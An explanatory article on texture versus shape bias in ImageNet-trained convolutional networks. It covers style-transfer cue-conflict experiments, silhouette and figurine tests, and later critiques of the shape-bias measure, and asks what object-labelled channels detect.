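# Texture bias in ImageNet-trained CNNs and what object-labelled channels detect

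## What a channel is, and what texture and shape mean

Texture bias is the tendency of an image classifier to identify an object by its surface, such as fur or skin, where a person would go by its shape. The term comes from research on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), image models that apply the same small learned filters at every position of a picture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the best-known case for it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using composite pictures. People called a cat with an elephant's skin a cat, while the CNNs mostly gave the class of the texture.

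The finding matters for interpretability, the field that studies what the parts of a neural network compute. Interpretability researchers often name a channel, one internal part of a CNN, after an object such as "dog" or "airplane" because the channel responds where that object appears in photographs. If the whole network recognizes dogs by their fur, a channel named "dog" may well detect fur. Whether it does depends on what a channel computes and on what "texture" and "shape" mean, and researchers have used both words in more than one sense.

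### Filters, channels and activation maps

The basic operation of a CNN is to slide a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across an image. At each position, the computer multiplies every number in the filter by the pixel value underneath it and adds up the products. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives a small example. The image is 3 by 3 pixels, with the values 0 to 8 in reading order. The filter is 2 by 2, with 0 and 1 in its top row and 2 and 3 in its bottom row. In the top left corner of the image, the sum is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. One step to the right it is 25, and the two positions below give 37 and 43. These four sums, arranged by position, form a new 2-by-2 grid.

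That filter doesn't detect any particular pattern, but the two-number filter (1, −1) detects vertical edges. Its output is 0 where two neighbouring pixels are equal, 1 where white turns to black, and −1 where black turns to white. Such a filter can be learned. The textbook's code starts from random numbers and adjusts them to reproduce the edge filter's output, and after ten rounds they are close to 1 and −1. Training a CNN adjusts thousands of filters at once in this way, with the correct class of each picture as the target.

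A channel, which many authors call a "unit", is the output of one learned filter. The grid of values it takes across one image is called an activation map (as in Fleuret's course notes, *Convolutions*) or a feature map. Bau (2021), in *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, describes a unit as a grid of neurons that all perform the same calculation, each at its own location. Researchers say that a channel fires where its value is high. Because the filter is the same everywhere, a channel that fires on an ear in one corner of a picture will fire on the same ear in another corner.

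The first layer's filters slide over the red, green and blue values of the image, and each of the second layer's filters slides over all the first layer's activation maps together. Between layers, the network sets negative values to zero, and occasionally a pooling step shrinks the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. A channel in the second layer can therefore respond to a combination of edges, such as a corner, and later channels can respond to combinations of combinations.

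### How the receptive field grows

The receptive field of a value in an activation map is the patch of the input image that can affect it. After one 3-by-3 filter the patch is 3 pixels wide, and after a second it is 5. Pooling speeds up the growth. Once a 2-by-2 pooling step has halved the map, neighbouring values in it lie two image pixels apart, and each further 3-by-3 filter widens the patch by four pixels instead of two. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a network without branches:

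$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $r$ is the width of the patch, $L$ the number of layers passed so far, $k_l$ the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$, and $s_i$ the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its window moves at each step. The formula is easy to apply to VGG-16, a standard CNN with five blocks, each with two or three 3-by-3 convolutions of stride 1 followed by a 2-by-2 pooling of stride 2.

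| Block | Convolutions | Pixels between neighbouring inputs | Receptive field after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 2×2×1 + 1 = 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 + 2×2×2 + 2 = 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 16 + 3×2×4 + 4 = 44 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 44 + 3×2×8 + 8 = 100 |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 100 + 3×2×16 + 16 = 212 |

The usual input is 224 pixels wide, so a channel in the second block can depend only on a patch about the size of a tuft of fur, while the receptive field of a channel in the fifth block can contain a whole dog.

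Even when the whole object fits inside a channel's receptive field, the channel may not depend on all of it. Pixels near the centre of the field have more influence on the channel's value because they have more paths through the network. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) finds that this influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve, so only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field has real influence. A channel with the whole dog in its receptive field may also respond only to the fur. Receptive field size is therefore mainly useful for showing that a channel with a small field cannot depend on the whole object.

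### ImageNet and four networks

Most networks in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The standard version has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). The classes come from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and the labels came largely from crowd workers. An annual competition on the data began in 2010, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports entries from more than fifty institutions. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues count about 40% of the classes as animals and about half as man-made objects. A network gives each class a score, and papers often report top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is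 among the five highest-scoring.

Geirhos and colleagues tested four ImageNet-trained networks, and the same names come up throughout the field:

- AlexNet (2012) has eight layers, and its success in the ImageNet competition turned computer vision towards CNNs.
- VGG-16 (2014) has sixteen layers with learned weights and uses small 3-by-3 filters throughout.
- GoogLeNet (2014) runs filters of several sizes side by side and joins their outputs.
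- ResNet-50 (2015) has fifty layers, with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. Its receptive field, 483 pixels, is wider than the image.

### Texture

In ordinary speech, a texture is the look or feel of a surface. Geirhos and colleagues use a wider, statistical definition, in which a texture is an image or image region with "spatially stationary statistics". This means that a summary of the picture, such as its average brightness or how often a dark edge lies next to a light one, is about the same wherever in the region you measure it. Fur fits this definition. A single bottle doesn't, because its neck and base give different results, but a crowd of bottles side by side does. Geirhos and colleagues often used such pictures as their textures for man-made classes, so a texture in this sense can contain a good deal of contour.

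The definition goes back to work on generating textures. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, passed an image through VGG-19, a slightly deeper sibling of VGG-16, and took the activation maps of a layer. For each pair of channels $i$ and $j$ they multiplied the two maps position by position and added up the results:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

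The Gram matrix of a layer has entries $G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$, where $F_{ik}$ is the value of channel $i$ at position $k$. It records which channels fire together, but not where. Shuffling the positions in the same way in every map leaves $G$ unchanged. Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until its Gram matrices matched those of an original image. The copy of a natural texture was almost indistinguishable from the original, but the copy of an ordinary ImageNet photograph kept small pieces intact and lost their arrangement. Matching deeper layers preserved bigger pieces, because the receptive fields there are bigger. How much shape a "texture" contains therefore depends on which layers' Gram matrices are matched.

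Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, define texture as repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail, and they count the contours of a part as shape. They would therefore call the outline of one bottle in the crowd local shape, whereas Geirhos and colleagues would count the whole crowd as texture. Because of this difference in definitions, two groups could agree on everything a network does and still disagree about whether it has a texture bias.

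### Silhouette, global shape and local shape

Geirhos and colleagues use "object shape" to mean all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. These include the silhouette, which is the object's outline in the flat picture, and the contours inside it, such as the line of a dog's jaw against its neck.

Shape can be global or local. Global shape is the arrangement of an object's contours over its whole extent, for example a head at one end, four legs below and a tail at the other end. Local shape is the contour within a small patch, such as an ear or a wheel rim, regardless of how the rest is arranged. Either can be destroyed while keeping much of the other, and Baker and colleagues tested both cases with six black silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly. First they cut the objects up and rearranged the parts. The correct class stayed among the network's top five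 answers for five of the six (for the sixth, a shirt, the top five included "sweatshirt"), while people with one second to look named only 23% of the scrambled objects. Then they kept the overall form but gave the outlines a saw-tooth edge. People named 92% of these at the same exposure, but the correct class wasn't in the network's top five for any of the six.

Six pictures are a small set, and scrambling also damages some local contour. Still, people and the network showed opposite patterns across the two results, which is hard to explain if "shape" is a single thing that a classifier either uses or ignores. Baker and colleagues concluded that the network had access to local contour features but not to global shape. For example, the same study included a simplified bear silhouette with an outline of mostly straight segments. VGG-19's top answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio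 couch", which have straight edges but are shaped nothing like a bear.

### Two accounts of how CNNs recognise objects

For some years, the standard explanation of CNNs was that they recognise objects by combining parts. Early layers respond to edges, later ones to simple shapes such as wheels and car windows, and the last ones to the car. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote in 2015 that later layers "detect objects as combinations of these parts", and Kriegeskorte wrote the same year that high-level units appear to learn the shapes that occur in natural images. Geirhos and colleagues, who quote both, call this the shape hypothesis. Some evidence supported it. Visualisations of what drives a channel often highlighted object parts in the higher layers, and Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck found that CNNs could name about 40% of plain silhouettes, which seems impossible without some information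 about shape. However, the saw-tooth experiment suggests that local shape might supply all of that information.

The rival account, which Geirhos and colleagues named the texture hypothesis, is that textures matter more than global shapes in CNN object recognition. Some evidence for it is that CNNs did badly on sketches, which have contours but no surface texture, and did well on texturised photographs, which had lost their global arrangement. More surprisingly, a simple linear classifier that Gatys and colleagues trained only on the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, against 88.6% for the full network.

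That comparison shows that the classifier can work without information about where channels fire, but not that small patches are enough. VGG-19 has one more convolution than VGG-16 in each of its last three blocks, so by the receptive-field formula a single value in its last pooling layer can depend on a patch 212 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 268 pixels wide, which is wider than the 224-pixel image. One such value may already encode an arrangement, and discarding the value's position does not remove it. Showing that small patches are enough would require keeping the receptive fields small.

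The two hypotheses also don't cover every case. A network that detects ears, paws and a wet nose, but not how they fit together, uses the shapes of parts without using the shape of the whole object.

### A channel that fires on dogs

Both hypotheses concern a whole network's answers, but the question about a labelled channel is narrower. Suppose a channel in the last block of VGG-16 fires on nearly every photograph of a dog. It might detect dogs, dog heads, or the kind of fur dogs have. All three are plausible because Bau's charts of labelled channels include "dog", "head" and "fur" as separate labels. An idealised detector of each would behave as follows.

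| Picture | Dog detector | Dog-head detector | Dog-fur detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a dog | fires | fires | fires |
| Dog with its head out of the frame | fires | does not fire | fires |
| Outline drawing of a dog | fires | fires | does not fire |
| Rug of dog-like fur | does not fire | does not fire | fires |

Nearly all the dog pictures in a collection of photographs belong in the top row, where the columns agree. Photographs of dogs almost always show fur and usually show the head, so a detector of either would score highly as a dog detector. Baker and colleagues point out more generally that texture and shape are so highly correlated in natural images that one learns little about which of them a network uses without first separating them.

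The activation map shows where in the picture the channel fires, and Network Dissection, a common method for naming channels, relies on it. If the peak is always on the head, the channel probably doesn't detect fur in general. But the head's fur, eyes and outline are all within a few dozen pixels of one another, so a peak there could come from any of them.

The network's classifications also can't show whether a channel responds to shape or texture. A network may encode shape and still classify by texture, because other cues overshadow the shape information before the output. Baker and colleagues call this the latency problem. A texture-biased network could therefore contain a channel that responds to the shape of a dog. Testing for this requires images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, which photographs rarely do.

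## How the cue-conflict experiment works and what it found

Geirhos and colleagues made cue-conflict images by computer. For their best-known example, they took a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin, and re-rendered the cat with the skin's texture. A standard ResNet-50 classified both source images correctly, with 71.1% for "tabby cat" and 81.4% for "Indian elephant". For the composite, its top answers were "Indian elephant" at 63.9%, "indri" (a lemur) at 26.4% and "black swan" at 9.6%. All other classes, including every kind of cat, shared the remaining 0.1% or so.

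A picture like this is called a cue-conflict image. A cue is any property of an object that a viewer could use to name it. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of these images, showed them to people and to four networks, and counted how many answers matched the shape and how many matched the texture.

### Style transfer

The composites are made with iterative style transfer, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge introduced in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015) to repaint photographs in the style of famous paintings. Like their texture synthesis, it adjusts random noise until VGG-19's activation maps meet a target, but it uses two targets, one from each source image.

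The content target comes from the picture that supplies the shape. Let $P_{ik}$ be the value of channel $i$ at position $k$ for that picture, and $F_{ik}$ the corresponding value for the image under construction. The content loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{content} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,k}\left(F_{ik} - P_{ik}\right)^2$$

The content loss is small only when the same channels fire in the same places in both images. Gatys and colleagues computed it in one layer, the second convolution of the fourth block. Matching a layer this deep preserves the objects and their arrangement but lets the exact pixel values vary.

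The style target consists of the Gram matrices of the picture that supplies the texture. These matrices do not record position. Suppose a layer has four positions and two channels, one for creases with values (2, 0, 2, 0) and one for grey skin with values (1, 0, 1, 0). The Gram entry for the pair is 2×1 + 0×0 + 2×1 + 0×0 = 4. If both patterns move to the last two positions, giving (0, 0, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 1, 1), the entry is still 4. But if the crease channel keeps its original values and the skin channel is active only where the crease channel is zero, with values (0, 1, 0, 1), the entry drops to 0. The matrix therefore records that creases and grey skin occur together, but not where they occur.

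Let $A^l$ be the Gram matrix of the texture picture in layer $l$, and $G^l$ that of the image under construction. The style loss is

$$E_l = \frac{1}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G^l_{ij} - A^l_{ij}\right)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{style} = \sum_l w_l E_l$$

where $N_l$ is the number of channels in the layer, $M_l$ the number of positions, and $w_l$ the weight of the layer. Gatys and colleagues used the first convolution of each of the five blocks, with a weight of one fifth each. The computer then minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

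$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{content} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{style}$$

At each step, the algorithm calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the total, then shifts all the pixels in the direction that lowers the total. Usually no image meets both targets exactly, so the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ determines which source shows more strongly. In the published paintings, the ratio was 1 to 1,000 or 1 to 10,000.

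The two targets don't completely separate shape from texture. By the receptive-field formula, a value in the deepest style layer can depend on a patch 156 pixels wide, so the "texture" can include sizeable pieces of contour. Burgert and colleagues raise this as one of their objections.

### The images

Geirhos and colleagues used 16 everyday categories: animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and other objects (chair, clock, oven, knife, bottle and keyboard). They collected 160 colour photographs for the shapes, ten per category, each showing one object on a white background. They collected 48 pictures for the textures, three per category. The animal textures were mostly patches of skin or fur that filled the frame, and the man-made textures were mostly pictures of many objects of the same kind.

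Geirhos and colleagues replaced every source picture that any of the four networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) misclassified. Without this rule the results would be hard to interpret, because a network that can't recognise a texture on its own would never give the texture answer, whatever its bias.

The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 combinations, too many to show one person in a session. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same category, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture. These images contain no conflict, so the researchers excluded them and analysed the other 1,200.

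### How people and networks answered

Ten people each saw all 1,280 images in a dark cabin. In each trial, they looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds, then the image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 200. They had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The noise was meant to limit feedback from later visual areas of the brain to earlier ones. The four networks have no such feedback, so this made the comparison fairer. The experimenters gave neutral instructions, telling people to click on the category they saw and that no answer was right or wrong.

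The networks gave probabilities for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and Geirhos and colleagues mapped these to the 16 categories using the WordNet hierarchy, in which "tabby cat", for example, falls under "cat". Unlike the human participants, the networks had no time limit and did not choose from icons.

### Tests with one cue at a time

Separate groups of people and the same four networks also classified pictures without conflicting cues: the original photographs, greyscale versions, black silhouettes, edge drawings and the texture pictures. An algorithm made the edge drawings by tracing a thin line wherever the brightness changed sharply. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

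| Pictures | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Greyscale | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Silhouettes | 44 | 49 | 48 | 54 | 75 |
| Edges | 40 | 28 | 24 | 18 | 87 |
| Textures | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The networks scored perfectly on photographs and textures because of the selection rule. The silhouette and edge rows are the informative ones, and people did much better than the networks on both. ResNet-50, the most accurate of the four on ImageNet, recognised only 18% of the edge drawings.

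A network might use shape in photographs and still fail on edge drawings because their statistics are so unfamiliar. The networks were trained on photographs, and an edge drawing differs from a photograph in more than its lack of texture. It has only two brightness values, for example, and most of it is blank. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this confound, which machine-learning researchers call domain shift.

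Baker and colleagues' silhouette tests suggest that the confound can be large. VGG-19 had the correct class among its top five answers for 20 of 40 black silhouettes on a white background, but for only 7 when the same figures were white on black and 9 when they were red on white. The shapes were identical each time, so the drop must come from the colours. Even a picture with no texture of its own can supply a misleading surface cue. For a different set of 40 outline drawings, "envelope" was among the network's top five answers 19 times. Baker and colleagues suspect that this happened because thin black lines on white resemble photographs of addressed envelopes.

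Cue-conflict images reduce this problem. They are full of colour and surface detail, and each combines cues from two source images that the network classifies correctly on their own. However, they aren't ordinary photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

### The shape-bias score

Each answer to a cue-conflict image can match the shape category, the texture category or neither. The score counts only the first two kinds. In notation close to that of *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), it is

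$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{shape}}{N_{shape} + N_{texture}}$$

Suppose a network classifies the 1,200 images and gives 180 shape answers, 620 texture answers and 400 answers that match neither. Its shape bias is 180 / (180 + 620) = 22.5%, and its texture bias is 77.5%. But only 15% of all 1,200 answers match the shape.

The example is close to real results. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained their own ResNet-50 and reported its shape and texture answers separately. The network gave the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%, a shape bias of 19.5%. The other 39.9% of its answers matched neither.

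A network that picked categories at random would match the shape and the texture equally often and score about 50%. A score of 50% therefore means that the network has no preference between the cues, and it may recognise neither. Shape can still influence a network with a low score. If the non-texture answers of Hermann's ResNet-50 had been spread evenly across the other 15 categories, only about 3.4% of its answers would have matched the shape. The actual figure was more than three times as high.

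### Results

Geirhos and colleagues measured a shape bias of 95.9% in people, 42.9% in AlexNet, 31.2% in GoogLeNet, 22.1% in ResNet-50 and 17.2% in VGG-16. All four networks classified images by texture more often than by shape, though AlexNet's texture bias was fairly weak.

Geirhos and colleagues found a similar bias in three more ImageNet-trained networks, one of them 152 layers deep and another designed to be very small. They also found it in a network trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection. But the ResNet-50 architecture doesn't force the bias, since a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images scored 81%.

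Three control experiments tested whether the difference between CNNs and people depended on the set-up. In the first, ten new people were told to ignore the texture and click on the shape, and they answered almost exactly as people had under neutral instructions. In the second, another ten were told to click on the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people use shape by default and find it very hard to ignore.

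People's 95.9% score may also partly reflect textures they couldn't recognise in a fifth of a second, rather than a preference for shape over a texture they had recognised. In the supplement to their paper, Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the data from people instructed to name the texture and found that these people were correct only 14.2% of the time, where guessing would give 6.25%. People had recognised 90% of the original texture pictures, so the textures must have become much harder to name once style transfer had applied them to another object.

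For the third control, Geirhos and colleagues replaced style transfer with a simpler method, filling the silhouettes with the texture pictures to make, for example, a cat-shaped piece of elephant skin on a white background. Thirty-two people again preferred shape. The networks' texture bias was weaker than with style transfer, which suggests that its size depends partly on how the images are made. Geirhos and colleagues consider these results harder to interpret, because filling a silhouette with a texture doesn't separate texture from shape as clearly as style transfer does.

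### Why AlexNet has two scores

The score for a given network can also vary between papers. Geirhos and colleagues reported 42.9% for AlexNet, but Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) got 26.4% on the same images in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*.

The selection of images doesn't explain the gap, because both groups left out the same 80 images. The groups also used different methods to convert 1,000 classes into 16 categories, but this had little effect in practice. Chen and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the classes within each category, whereas Hermann and colleagues added them. The two methods can pick different categories. If one category has ten classes at 3% each and another has two at 10% each, adding picks the first (30% against 20%) and averaging picks the second (10% against 3%). But when both groups tested the AlexNet that comes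 with the PyTorch software library, they got 26.9% by adding and 26.4% by averaging.

The remaining possible explanation is the learned weights. Geirhos and colleagues used weights from sources for Caffe, an older library, for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, but PyTorch weights for ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues used PyTorch weights for all their models. Their ResNet-50 score is within a tenth of a point of the original, but their AlexNet and GoogLeNet scores are not. Geirhos and colleagues later tested PyTorch versions too, and got 25.3% for AlexNet and 9.2% for VGG-16.

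Two networks with the same architecture can differ this much because of how they were trained. The PyTorch versions were trained on random crops, each covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph and resized to the standard size. A small crop of a dog shows plenty of fur but little of the outline, so training on random crops may make shape a less reliable guide. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training the same architectures with random crops and with fixed centre crops.

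| Network | Geirhos and colleagues, original score | PyTorch weights, all groups | Hermann and colleagues, random crops | Hermann and colleagues, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 25.3–26.9% | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 9.2–10% | 11.2% | 15.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 25.1% | not tested | not tested |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% (PyTorch weights) | 22.1–22.2% | 19.5% | 28.4% |

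Centre crops raised the shape bias of all three architectures tested from the table. For AlexNet and VGG-16, the random-crop scores are close to the PyTorch results and the centre-crop scores are close to the original ones. Cropping therefore probably explains most of the gap, though the Caffe and PyTorch versions may also differ in other ways. The direction of the bias stays the same across all these changes, but a single figure such as 42.9% describes one trained copy of AlexNet, not the architecture in general.

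### Baker and colleagues' test of shape

Baker and colleagues published their study within weeks of the first version of Geirhos and colleagues' paper. They also used images whose shape and texture conflicted, but they made them without style transfer. They filled each of 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of man-made objects, with the surface of something else. The images included a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, a camel with zebra stripes and an airplane with otter fur. They gave the images to VGG-19 and scored its answers against all 1,000 classes.

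VGG-19's first choice was the shape class for 5 images, the texture class for 4 and something else for the remaining 31. Geirhos and colleagues' score would put its shape bias at 5/9, or 56%, though nine answers are far too few for a reliable figure. Baker and colleagues also compared the probabilities the network gave the two classes, and texture's was higher for 23 images and shape's for 17. The same group later wrote, in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, that networks classified such images based on texture. The counts support a weaker claim, that neither cue was enough for VGG-19 to recognise most of the images.

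The averages also hide a large difference between animals and man-made objects.

| Result for VGG-19 | 20 man-made objects | 20 animals |
|---|---|---|
| Shape class more probable than texture class | 14 | 3 |
| Shape class among the top five | 7 | 1 |
| Texture class among the top five | 3 | 4 |
| Average rank of the shape class, out of 1,000 | 87 | 331 |
| Average rank of the texture class, out of 1,000 | 250 | 65 |

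Baker and colleagues suggest several explanations for the difference between animals and man-made objects. Texture is a better guide to animals, because leopards all have similar fur while a sofa can have almost any pattern. Animals also change their outline as they move. A man-made object often has a distinctive part, such as the claw of a hammer, that a network could recognise without using the object's overall shape. If channels follow the same pattern as the network's answers, a channel named "dog" is more likely to depend on texture than one named "airplane". But the network could fail on man-made shapes too. VGG-19 gave the otter-furred airplane almost no chance of being an airplane, and its top three answers were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook".

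In the next experiment, Baker and colleagues used photographs of 20 glass figurines, which have the shape of an animal or object but the wrong material. Neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet ranked the correct class first for any of them. VGG-19 had the correct class in its top five for two, a shark and a grand piano, and AlexNet for none. The researchers then tried five more glass pianos and VGG-19 missed them all, so its success with the first piano probably came from some detail of that picture.

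Unfamiliar image statistics are a less plausible explanation for these failures than for the failures on line drawings, because the figurines are real objects in ordinary photographs, with shading and depth. The wrong answers also often matched the figurine's material. For a glass peacock, the network's top five answers included "water jug" and "pitcher", and other common mistakes were "goblet", "vase" and "hourglass". The experiment shows that a clearly visible overall shape was rarely enough for VGG-19 to name the object when the usual surface was missing. It doesn't show whether the network would classify a dog by its fur rather than its outline, since the figurines have no fur.

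## What the cue-conflict score does and does not show

The cue-conflict score measures which cue determines a network's answer when shape and texture point to different classes. Photographs rarely contain such a conflict, since a photographed elephant has both the skin and the outline of an elephant. A network that classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant may therefore still need the outline to recognise elephants in photographs. Burgert and colleagues distinguish a network's preference between conflicting cues from its reliance on a cue, which is how much accuracy it loses when that cue is missing. The composites measured only preference, and the measured preference depends on how strongly each cue appears in the test images.

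### How much of the picture each cue fills

Style transfer applies the texture to the whole image, while the object fills only part of it. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) tested whether this imbalance alone could produce a texture preference.

Wolff and Wolff began with artificial pictures built from ten features: three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. Each class was a pair of features on a black background. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on five classes at a time, then showed it pairs that mixed features from different classes. The network more often chose the class of the feature that covered more pixels, whether that feature was a shape, a texture or a colour. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences swapped too. Preference for a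 feature also fell when its colour varied within the class, when it resembled a feature of another class, or when it was missing from some of the training pictures.

These features are much simpler than fur or an animal's outline, so the more important test used Geirhos and colleagues' composites. Wolff and Wolff edited these composites and gave them to an unmodified ImageNet-trained ResNet-50.

| Edit to the composites | Shape bias | Answers matching either cue |
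|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| Background replaced by a landscape | 55.2% | 58.8% |
| Background masked | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Background masked, incomplete objects left out | 72.8% | 66.5% |
| Background masked, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 57.1% |
| Background masked, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 42.7% |

Masking the background was enough to turn a texture preference into a shape preference. When Wolff and Wolff gradually restored the original background, the texture preference rose in proportion. They shrank the objects because halving an object's width reduces its textured area to a quarter but its outline only to half its length.

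Masking the background reduced texture answers and also raised the share of all answers that matched the shape from 14% to 44% (calculated by multiplying the two columns). The plain background probably helped by making the outline easier to see, but the landscape version has no plain background and still scored above 50%. The direction of the bias therefore depends partly on the test images. About 22% of the answers on the masked composites still matched the texture.

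Geirhos and colleagues had also tested texture-filled silhouettes on a white background, and the networks still preferred texture. Wolff and Wolff attribute this to the loss of contours inside the object, which style transfer keeps. The results of *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (Baker, Cutler and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. Baker and colleagues made 120,000 images of three-dimensional object models with substituted surfaces, with and without shading. Shading reduced the networks' texture bias, though people were still much better than any network at naming the shape. It helped people most with unusual viewpoints and networks most with standard ones. Baker and colleagues therefore argue that networks treat shading as one more surface cue, whereas people use it to work out an object's three-dimensional form.

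### What a texture answer and a ratio can hide

Burgert and colleagues also object that the texture pictures contain more than texture. Style transfer copies their colours and pieces of their contours, so a boat rendered with a "chair texture" contains recognisable bits of chair. A network that answers "chair" may be responding to those bits, which Burgert and colleagues would count as local shape. They also suspect that the human data are biased, because people answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette.

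People also find many of the textures hard to identify. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, 88 people named the shape or the texture in a sample of the composites. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. This is another reason to doubt that people's near-total shape bias comes purely from preference.

Another problem is that the score is a ratio, so it rises when a network gives fewer texture answers, even if it gets no better at shape. Hermann and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 to name objects and another to tell how far a picture had been rotated, then fitted both with new ImageNet classification layers. The rotation network had the higher shape bias, 32.3% against 21.9%, but it gave the shape answer for 14.2% of the composites and the object network for 13.5%. Nearly all of the difference in shape bias came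 from texture answers, which the object network gave for 48.2% of the composites and the rotation network for 29.8%.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) similarly reports that training networks on stylized images raised their shape bias about as much as masking the background texture in the test images did for ordinary networks. A high score can therefore reflect suppressed texture, better use of shape, or both.

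*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* proposes a replacement that scores each cue separately. The new test uses 20 classes, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten mainly by texture, such as brain coral. The score for a cue is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct class among all the network's classes. Ranks of 1, 2 and 100 would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.5. On this test, texture made up 0.49 of a standard ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the original composites. The new figure shows that the network can use distinctive shapes about as well as distinctive textures when each appears in a clean form. It is weaker evidence about how the network recognises dogs, which have both a typical form and typical fur.

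### Removing one cue at a time

To measure reliance directly, Burgert and colleagues took ordinary photographs, weakened one cue and recorded how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and altered them in four ways:

- **Global shape:** they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. In a 224-pixel image, each piece is about 75 pixels wide.
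- **Local shape:** they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- **Texture:** they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges.
- **Colour:** they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people saw the pictures as briefly as in the original experiment, but they chose from written category names instead of icons and could answer "not clear". For the networks, Burgert and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the classes in a category and counted the answer as correct only if the sum exceeded 0.5.

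The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXt is a modernised CNN from 2022. Vision transformers (ViT, DeiT, Swin and CLIP's image network) cut a picture into patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information across them. CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions.

| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
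|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 (small CNN) | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
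| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The 6-by-6 shuffle reduced accuracy the most for every network and for people. The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy, compared with about a fifth when the filter smoothed the texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training or a different architecture can reduce this reliance considerably.

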